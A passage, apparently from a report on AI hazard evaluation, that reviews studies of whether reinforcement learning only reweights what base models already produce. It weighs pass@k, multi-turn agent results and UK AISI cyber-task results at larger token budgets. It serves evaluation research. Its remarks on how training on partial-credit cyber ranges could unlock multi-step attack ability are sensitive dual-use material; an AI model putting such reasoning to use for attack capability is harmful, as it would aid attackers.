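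They also examined the solutions themselves, using perplexity. This is the exponential of the average of −ln p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token, so a lower value means the text was more likely under the model. For each of two AIME problems, they generated 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained one, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

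The perplexity evidence is weaker than the comparison of solved problems, partly because it covers only two problems. Perplexity also averages over every token, so a single decisive step that the base model is very unlikely to take can have little effect on it. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1% but makes the whole answer 10,000 times less likely.

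A later experiment suggests that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the improvement. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write answers to AIME problems but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens, which recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution but needed help at particular points, which would barely affect an average over all tokens.

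### Distillation, and the limits of the experiments

Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much larger model R1, and the resulting model scored clearly above its base across the whole range of k. A developer who also uses a stronger model's outputs can therefore exceed the base model's pass@k.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current RLVR methods and left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model. The longest run they reported in their controlled experiment lasted 450 steps. The tasks were also single-turn, so the model gave one answer and had no chance to act, see the result and revise. They named prolonged training and multi-turn interaction as the most promising ways to surpass the base model.

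The models were small and open. The conference slides extend the range to 72 billion parameters and add a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which was near the frontier in reasoning in mid-2025. The outcome was the same. None of the models is close to what leading companies release now.

### The guessing objection

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Lucky guesses could therefore explain part of a base model's rise at large k.

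In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure based on this objection, CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to the answer) are correct. The formula is otherwise the usual estimator of pass@k.

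Checking the reasoning by hand would have taken too long, so they used another language model, with 8 billion parameters, as the judge. It checked each chain of thought several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. When a model had a few correct answers but the judge had rejected the reasoning behind every one, they read the reasoning themselves and agreed with the rejections.

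They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained model that Yue and colleagues had tested. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. When an answer counted only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the solutions.

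On other tests the stricter measure changed little. The base model still caught up on MATH500 and on AMC23, another competition set. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues think this is because the model was trained on problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has many physics questions with free-form answers.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they read every correct answer to the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model did so on 23.

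For the AIME, the researchers first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked much the same. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning on five of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model on four of six, so guessing helped both models.

Half a dozen problems are too few to outweigh the results from a judge that assessed many attempts. The judge could be biased, for instance if it rejects a base model's untidy but valid reasoning more often than a trained model's orderly reasoning, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it is a limitation. Even so, their result makes it doubtful that base models really catch up on the hardest competition problems, though they still catch up on moderately difficult ones under the stricter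 test.

The two groups disagree about programming, where lucky passes are too rare for guessing to explain either group's result. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones in programming too. Wen and colleagues tested a different trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, and found that it stayed ahead of the distilled model it came from on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. The training recipe probably matters, and so does problem difficulty. Another trained model, Skywork-OR1, led at large k only on medium and hard problems.

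Whether lucky successes should count in a hazard evaluation depends on what an attacker needs. An exploit that works is dangerous even if the model's explanation of it is wrong, but a correct guess on a multiple-choice biology question doesn't help an attacker. Random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%, so pass@k scores on such a test become meaningless after a handful of attempts.

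### Why training can lose rare successes

Researchers use "pass@k inversion" to mean that a trained model does better than its base model with one attempt but worse with many. Pure reweighting cannot cause this.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so a problem contributes no signal if all eight attempts fail. This happens 92% of the time at a success rate of 1% and 43% of the time at 10%.

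When every sampled attempt at a difficult problem fails, that problem contributes nothing to the update. But the same weights serve every problem, so updates from easier ones keep making the model more likely to use its usual approaches. If a rare correct approach loses probability before training has sampled and rewarded it, it becomes even less likely to be rewarded.

This may also explain why the KL penalty helped so little. Zhou notes that developers usually estimate the penalty from the current model's attempts. Once the model stops producing a particular solution, that solution no longer appears in the estimate, so the penalty does nothing to bring it back.

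Zhou's experiments add less than the reasoning does and should not count as independent confirmation. He reports three training runs on Omni-MATH in which, on average, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. One run's pass@1 and pass@256 on both Omni-MATH and MATH500 exactly match those of Yue and colleagues' 150-step model, although Zhou reports training for 1,000 steps. His counts of lost problems also seem to conflict, since he reports 654 among problems with low success rates but only 201 overall.

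Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, and so provides a training signal, but includes no example of a rare correct method. If a model solves a problem half the time but uses the rare method in only 1% of attempts, this probability is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. Training on such a group can raise the total probability of success while making the rare method less likely.

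Losing one method hardly affects pass@k on a problem that the model solves half the time with other methods. To test whether coverage could also fall across problems, Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes that each had only one correct route. They found that pass@k could fall on these mazes too.

Their remedy gives less weight to groups in which the model does well. In its simplest form, each group's weight is the share of its attempts that failed, so a group with seven successes in eight gets a weight of one-eighth. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 on mathematics tests from 64.1% to 70.3% without lowering pass@1.

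At least part of the inversion therefore comes from a correctable flaw in common training methods. A developer who uses a better method may keep most of the rare successes, so an evaluator cannot assume that a base model will always show more capability than its trained version at large k.

### Newer models and more direct tests

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two Qwen3 base models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 512 attempts at each. They trained the models themselves and removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

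| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B trained | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B trained | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

The base models caught up only at about 256 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answer. Guessing numbers at random would give a pass@256 of 23% on these problems, so the objection that correct answers may be lucky guesses applies at the point where the base models catch up.

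It applies much less to the left side of the table. Four attempts by either base model solved about as many problems as one attempt by its trained version. This is a rough measure of the effect of training, and four is far fewer than the hundreds of attempts that advocates of pass@k have in mind. However, the averages may come from solving different problems, and training may have multiplied the odds of success on some problems by far more.

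With the smaller model, the hybrid that took 4% of its tokens from the trained model solved 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, clearly more than the trained model alone. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a trained model's own pass@k misses some of the useful things it has learned. They do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never produce, since no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model could write.

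Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested more directly whether a base model could already solve problems that it gets right after training. They picked 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved 60% of them within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

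The result is clear, but the problems were not very hard for the base model, which solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt. They were selected because the model had failed them once, under one method of choosing tokens. The experiment did not examine successes that occur once in a thousand attempts. With only 29 problems, the true share of problems like these that the base model can solve could be as low as about 90%.

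The same team examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 13 points during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Most of the change involved about ten features, and those that training strengthened mainly tracked arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks that set off formulas. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the model from before this training, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model.

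In short training runs, much of the measured gain came from the model presenting answers in a format that the automatic check could read. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The formatting result suggests that if a base model fails mainly because of its format, evaluators could recover many of the missing successes with a more tolerant check or a few worked examples in the prompt, which would take less compute than a large k.

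### Sampling a base model more cleverly

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match a trained model's accuracy without training. They raised the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because it covers every possible text, so they approximated it step by step. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The algorithm keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are, and repeats the rewriting step ten times before moving on to the next block.

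With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for the same model after GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reached 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO model, which had trained only on mathematics. The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It also kept the variety that GRPO lost, and at large k its pass@k on MATH500 matched the base model's.

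Lowering the temperature alone brought the base model to 69.0% on MATH500, roughly three-quarters of the gain from the more elaborate method. Base models' single-attempt scores are very sensitive to the prompt and sampling settings. For plain Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du report 49.8% with ordinary sampling and 62.8% at a low temperature, while Yue and colleagues, with a different prompt and settings, measured 34.5%. Part of the apparent gain from training therefore comes from comparing the trained model with a badly sampled base model.

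Karan and Du's method, power sampling, needs no verifier. This matters for the fourth premise, that attackers can recognise a success, because someone who cannot tell good answers from bad could still use extra computation to get a single better answer.

However, power sampling favours the answers the model is already most likely to give, so it helps only if the correct answers are among them. If a wrong answer is ten times as likely as the right one, power sampling raises that ratio to 10,000. It would therefore suppress the rare successes that are the reason for using a large k.

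The tests by Zhang and colleagues fit this. With Qwen3-4B on MATH500, power sampling raised pass@1 by about two points, but with eight attempts per problem it solved 400 of the 500 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 408. On the AIME, it gave no consistent gain over simpler methods, at least with answers limited to 8,192 tokens, and the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

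### How far this supports the first premise

Premise 1 is best supported where the base model already succeeds at least once in every few hundred attempts. Several groups, using different methods, have found that short RLVR on small models mostly makes existing successes more frequent in that range. Training also makes some correct answers rarer, so the premise is not literally true even there. This does not weaken the argument for testing base models, because such tests can reveal abilities that the trained version has nearly lost.

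These experiments provide almost no evidence about success rates well below one in a thousand, because hardly anyone made enough attempts to see such successes. On the hardest AIME problems, and in programming, where results conflict, training may have added something the base model lacked, or it may have multiplied a very small chance of success by a large factor. An experiment with 1,024 attempts per problem cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

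None of the studies measures a dangerous capability. Their problems come with an answer key or unit tests and need only one written reply, whereas an attack on a network requires many actions with tools. The developers also rewarded the models for solving the kind of problem being tested, which they would normally not do for making a weapon. The Minerva result suggests that gains from competition mathematics may not transfer even to physics questions. Evaluators therefore cannot use the finding that four base attempts roughly equal one trained attempt, or the crossing point near 256, as a sampling budget for a cyber or biology evaluation.

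## Experiments in which trained models solve tasks their base models do not

Other groups report that, after reinforcement learning, models solve tasks they had previously failed at every attempt. Training that learns only from successes cannot begin without one, so each of these experiments needed another way to get the model to its first reward. The method used affects what the result implies for premise 1, the claim that RLVR only reweights what a base model already samples. Most of the experiments started from models that had already had some post-training, so they show what further training adds to those models, not to base models.

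### Much longer training

A prominent example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA introduced in 2025. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of one model in this series. NVIDIA started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, then trained it in eight successive runs on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took about 16,000 hours of processor time.

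Several features of the recipe helped with problems that the model rarely or never solved. Programs earned credit for the share of tests they passed, and attempts at puzzles and instruction-following tasks could also earn partial credit. The researchers sampled at a high temperature, 1.2, and made 16 or 32 attempts per problem. They kept a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model but replaced the reference with the current model from time to time, which lets gains compound. If each of eight stages tripled the odds of success on a task, together they would multiply the odds by 6,561.

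The model's average score rose by 54.8 points on logic puzzles, but only about 14 on mathematics and programming. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model wrote its answers in the usual format for mathematics problems instead of using the required tags, so it failed even simple arithmetic. In some of the harder puzzle categories, the trained model still often made no meaningful progress.

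Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, later compared ProRL models with their starting model using far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on the puzzles. The starting model caught up on nine types of puzzle. In one hard graph-colouring task, for example, it solved 12% of the questions in one attempt and the trained model solved 96%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. The starting model overtook the trained one on three other types. The trained model still led with the most attempts on only three types, including a version of graph colouring with 20 points.

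On 3,404 questions of all kinds, a later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model had not, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were mathematics questions.

Even for those 48 questions, the base model's success rate may not be zero. A run of 16,384 failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one in 5,500. Training would have to multiply the odds by about 5,500 to raise that rate to 50%, and eight stages that each tripled the odds would be more than enough. The experiment therefore cannot show whether ProRL created new solutions or made extremely rare ones common. The difference hardly matters for an evaluator limited to 1,000 attempts, because the base model's score would probably miss the ability in either case.

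Some models trained in shorter runs also stay ahead of their base models, but researchers have tested them with fewer attempts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that a trained version of Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model on two sets of competition math problems. The comparison stopped at 128 attempts, fewer than some of the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments needed to catch up.

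### Partial credit on unfamiliar puzzles

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, designed a cleaner test using new puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They also invented a text language for writing the solutions, so the model could not have seen any during pretraining. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

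The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all of them.

Rewarding only complete solutions did not work, because every attempt failed and GRPO had nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fully correct. At that point they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps or so, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. (Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".)

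The long wait makes sense given the number of attempts in a training run. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a success about every 13 steps. Because all the puzzles in the family need a similar method, a success on one can make success on the others more likely, which doesn't happen when an evaluator samples each puzzle separately.

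No successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles amounts to at least 12,800 failures, which puts the average success rate below about one in 4,300 with 95% confidence. The same result on a single puzzle would be weak evidence. If the training puzzles were equally hard, a success rate just under the one-in-4,300 limit would have produced a success about every six steps of the all-or-nothing training. That training made no progress, so either the true rate was lower or successes that rare taught the model too little.

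This experiment is a stronger challenge to premise 1 than ProRL, because the first stage of training did not depend on successes. Pure reweighting treats all failures alike, but partial credit makes a program that passes most of the tests more likely than one that passes few, which may bring the model much closer to a complete solution. The bound that links a base model's pass@k to the success rate after reweighting does not cover this kind of training.

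The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried practice on easier puzzles in place of partial credit. Practice on recognising colour patterns led to success on the target family, but practice on about equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers did not. A developer therefore needs either a graded reward that leads towards the goal or related tasks that are solved in a similar way.

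In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same starting model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained it on each complication separately, such as a moving box or gravity. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none, but still failed nearly all problems that needed a different kind of solution. Evaluators should therefore allow for the possibility that training improves performance on tasks outside the training set.

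### A few worked solutions from a stronger model

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model to overcome the absence of successes. They sampled each of five models up to 256 times on every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then picked 20 to 43 problems near the edge of what the model could solve, had the teacher write out solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them before training it with ordinary GRPO. They repeated the whole cycle three times, choosing new problems each time.

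The trained models' pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was on average 9.8 points higher than the starting models', while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these but still left 350 problems unsolved in total, which implies that they failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

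A model that fails any one of the 538 problems 256 times could still have a success rate of up to 1.2% on it. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues measured 68% for the Qwen3-8B base model on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The two groups used different problem sets and settings, but the size of the gap suggests that formatting or limits on answer length held back the models in Cai and colleagues' newer study. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 problems from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The starting model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

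This result does not strictly contradict premise 1, which concerns RLVR alone, because the teacher's solutions added outside information, as distillation does. The result is a bigger problem for premise 2, that the base model's pass@k bounds what training can bring out, because the outside help was so small. A developer, or someone with stolen weights, could probably obtain a few dozen worked solutions in many fields.

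### Counting turns as well as attempts

The tasks described so far each require one written answer. An agent can also act, see what happens and decide what to do next, so its success also depends on T, the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) combines k and T in a measure called PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds. With T = 0, the agent has no access to its tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

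Extra searches within an attempt let an agent build on earlier results, which extra attempts do not. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must search for the film to learn the director's name, then search for the director. It cannot carry out this plan in attempts limited to one search each, however many it gets, although a lucky search or guess may still produce the answer.

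Zhai and colleagues tested models on 100 of these two-step questions, with a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy by GRPO on 200 other questions, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained a second copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts per test question at several values of T.

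| Model | T = 0, k = 64 | T = 1, k = 64 | T = 2, k = 64 | T = 5, k = 64 | T = 5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3 | 67 | 76 | 77 | 36.3 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 9 | 71 | 80 | 81 | 33.5 |
| Trained by imitation | 20 | 54 | 72 | 73 | 27.4 |

With one search, the starting model solved 67% of the two-step questions within 64 attempts, so many of them did not strictly require two steps. A second search added nine percentage points, and three more searches added only one.

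Reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse with one attempt but four points better with 64, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, and say the starting model could not answer the newly solved questions "at any sampling budget".

The evidence for this is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that it solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (the exact two-sided p-value). The same split appeared on 100 questions that needed two independent searches. Pooling both sets gives ten gains and two losses, with a p-value of about 0.04, but the choice to pool was made after seeing the results, and the data still come from a single training run. The number of two-step questions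 solved also rose from 78 to 81 in the last 150 of the 1,000 training steps, which is nearly as large as the change in dispute. 64 failures on a question are also compatible with a success rate as high as 4.6%.

The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine two-step questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and the imitation-trained model solved one that the other missed (p about 0.02). Imitation also reduced the number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to 15. However, imitation does not always narrow what a model can do. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on one set of mathematics problems and found that imitation maintained or raised pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four.

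Zhai and colleagues found that, on the five newly solved questions, the starting model usually made a good first search but then rephrased the question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The trained model more often copied the right name into its second search. Zhai and colleagues describe this change as reweighting strategies the model already had. That explanation is compatible with premise 1, even though they present the result as an expansion of capability.

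### Better recovery without better single steps

In a larger study, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on interactive tasks: crossing a grid in the game FrozenLake, writing programs with feedback from tests, calling software tools, and querying databases. The trained models stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The same was true with two other training algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

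The lead depended on the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks the smaller model solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO training.

| Task (full number of turns) | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
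| Tool calls (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, training did not help on any of the four tasks. Some FrozenLake and tool-calling tasks are impossible in so few turns, but both models remained well below the highest possible score. An agent can in principle succeed at programming and database queries on its first turn.

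To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the base and trained models in the same situations partway through tasks and sampled 16 next actions from each. In FrozenLake they could calculate the exact value of every move, and in programming they counted the tests each program passed. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. On average, its individual steps were no better than the base model's, and perhaps slightly worse.

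The researchers then introduced mistakes. In FrozenLake they forced a move that took the agent further from its goal, and in programming they had a smaller model damage the code. From these positions, the trained model chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time. It completed the task in 51.3% of FrozenLake cases, compared with 38.6% for the starting model, and in 38.5% of programming cases, compared with 22.9%. After a failed tool call, the trained model's next call was correct 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model. The forced moves and damaged code may differ from the mistakes models make on their own, but the failed tool calls came from the models' own attempts.

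The lack of improvement in single steps is partly due to the training method. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training and told the model how many remained, its single steps improved. With a quarter of the turns, it solved on average 7.5 percentage points more tasks than after standard training. Standard training with many turns does little to discourage mistakes that the model can repair later.

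### How small gains per step add up

Better recovery can change the outcome of a long task, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a task has n independent steps, each with probability p of success, and every step must succeed. The chance of completing the task is then p^n.

| Steps in the task | Success rate with 80% per step | Success rate with 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 1.7 |
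| 20 | 1 in 87 | 1 in 2.8 |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 13 |
| 100 | 1 in 4.9 billion | 1 in 170 |

A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time can do every step, and an evaluator could see this from a handful of attempts at each. But its pass@1,000 on the whole 50-step task is only 1.4%. The evaluator would need about 70,000 attempts to have a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, which would take eight years of running time at an hour per attempt. If training raised the success rate per step to 95%, the evaluator would probably see a success within a couple of dozen attempts.

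Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 95% multiplies the odds of success at that step by less than five, but it multiplies the odds of completing all 50 steps by about 5,800. Training that only reweights actions the model already takes often can therefore produce what looks like an entirely new ability.

A model can make the same gain by learning to recover from mistakes, even if its first choices don't improve. Suppose that after training the model still chooses the right action 80% of the time, but has learned to repair three-quarters of its mistakes. Each step then ends well 95% of the time (80% + 0.75 × 20%). A successful attempt at the 50-step task would include about eight repaired mistakes on average, so if each repair takes one extra turn, the attempt needs about 58 turns. With a limit of 50 turns, the model couldn't repair any mistakes and still finish, so it would succeed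 no more often than before training. This resembles what Zhu and colleagues saw when turns were scarce.

Smaller improvements compound too. A model that repairs 40% of its mistakes completes the 50-step task about once in 600 attempts, and one that repairs 50% completes it about once in 190.

Real tasks are less regular than this. An agent can often reach its goal by several routes, which makes success more likely than in the table. Almost all the difficulty may also lie in one step. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance at that step and rarely fails at the others, its chance at the whole task is also about one in 1,000, and a few thousand attempts would probably produce a success. The arithmetic applies best to tasks with many moderately difficult steps.

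Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation and support it with likelihoods from Terminal-Bench. The probabilities that the starting model gave to the trained model's individual actions largely overlapped with those it gave to its own. But over whole successful attempts by the trained model, the trained model was up to about 10^99 times as likely as the starting model to write the exact text (a natural log ratio of about 228).

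That number is weak evidence about the starting model's chance of success. It applies only to the exact wording of particular recorded attempts, and an agent can complete the same task with countless other sequences of words and commands. The starting model's own successful attempts had a log ratio of about 26, so the trained model was some 200 billion times as likely to write them, yet the starting model had produced them in an ordinary test. To estimate the chance of success, an evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all successful attempts, and nobody can list them all.

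### Where premise 1 fails, and why it matters for cyberattacks

A language model gives some probability to every text, so no experiment could show that training created a solution to which the starting model gave zero probability. But premise 1 is useful to an evaluator only if "what the base model already samples" means what it produces within some feasible number of attempts. By that definition, the Manufactoria result contradicts the premise at 128 attempts per puzzle, and a few of the ProRL puzzles may contradict it at more than a thousand. In long tasks, the premise can be false of the task as a whole even when it is true of every step.

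A cyberattack on a network is much more like these long tasks than like a competition mathematics problem. The attacker has to find a way in, learn what is there, obtain credentials and move from one machine to the next, and each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Commands that fail usually return an error message, which gives an agent a chance to correct itself. Terminal-Bench is the most similar of the tasks in these studies, and the trained models also kept their lead on it as attempts increased. Cyber ranges, the practice networks on which evaluators test such attacks, also make it easy to award partial credit, for example for each machine the agent reaches. A developer could therefore train a model on them even if the model had never completed a full attack.

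Some mistakes in a real attack are irreversible, unlike those in a practice network that tolerates mistakes. If a failed action alerts the defenders, the ability to recover matters less and the quality of each step matters more. A model trained in such a practice network might then gain less in a real attack than its practice score suggests.

Some parts of an attack also resemble the mathematics problems. Finding a flaw in a given program may depend on one rare insight, and a test can confirm whether the resulting exploit works. Sampling a base model many times could plausibly reveal whether it can find such flaws. It is much less likely to reveal whether the same model, after further training, could carry an attack through dozens of steps. If the base model scored zero on the full attack, that would be weak evidence that the trained model would also fail.

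## Hazard evaluations repeated at larger budgets

None of the training studies measured a dangerous ability. The best evidence on how hazard scores change with the budget comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release. In 2026 it ran many of its cyber tests with far more tokens per attempt than evaluators usually allow. Most of this work examines longer attempts, whereas pass@k measures success across separate attempts. Making attempts longer can affect a score very differently from making more of them.

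### What longer attempts reveal

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed results on 71 of these tasks from ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. This total includes everything the model rereads at each step, so much less of it is new text. When the history grew too long to process at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model was told whether it had completed the task and could continue if it hadn't.

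AISI published its first results in March 2026 with Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved. Models released before November 2025 gained less. They often lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

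A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the tasks the models attempted. AISI timed human experts on some of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

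The budget also changes comparisons between models. AISI found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. But OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over another model on an exploitation test shrank when the limit rose from 300 turns to 600.

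Long tasks show the effect most clearly. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an agent must complete 32 steps in sequence to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt rose roughly as a power of the time a human needs, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit prevents success on the longest tasks first.

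McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on the narrow tasks even at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million.

Longer attempts do not improve scores on every evaluation. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored by another model against physician-written rubrics, the scores of all six models tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Allowing up to 10 million added only 0.3 points. HealthBench resembles many biology evaluations in that the model gives advice it cannot check, though it does not measure dangerous knowledge. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit.

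### Longer attempts or more of them

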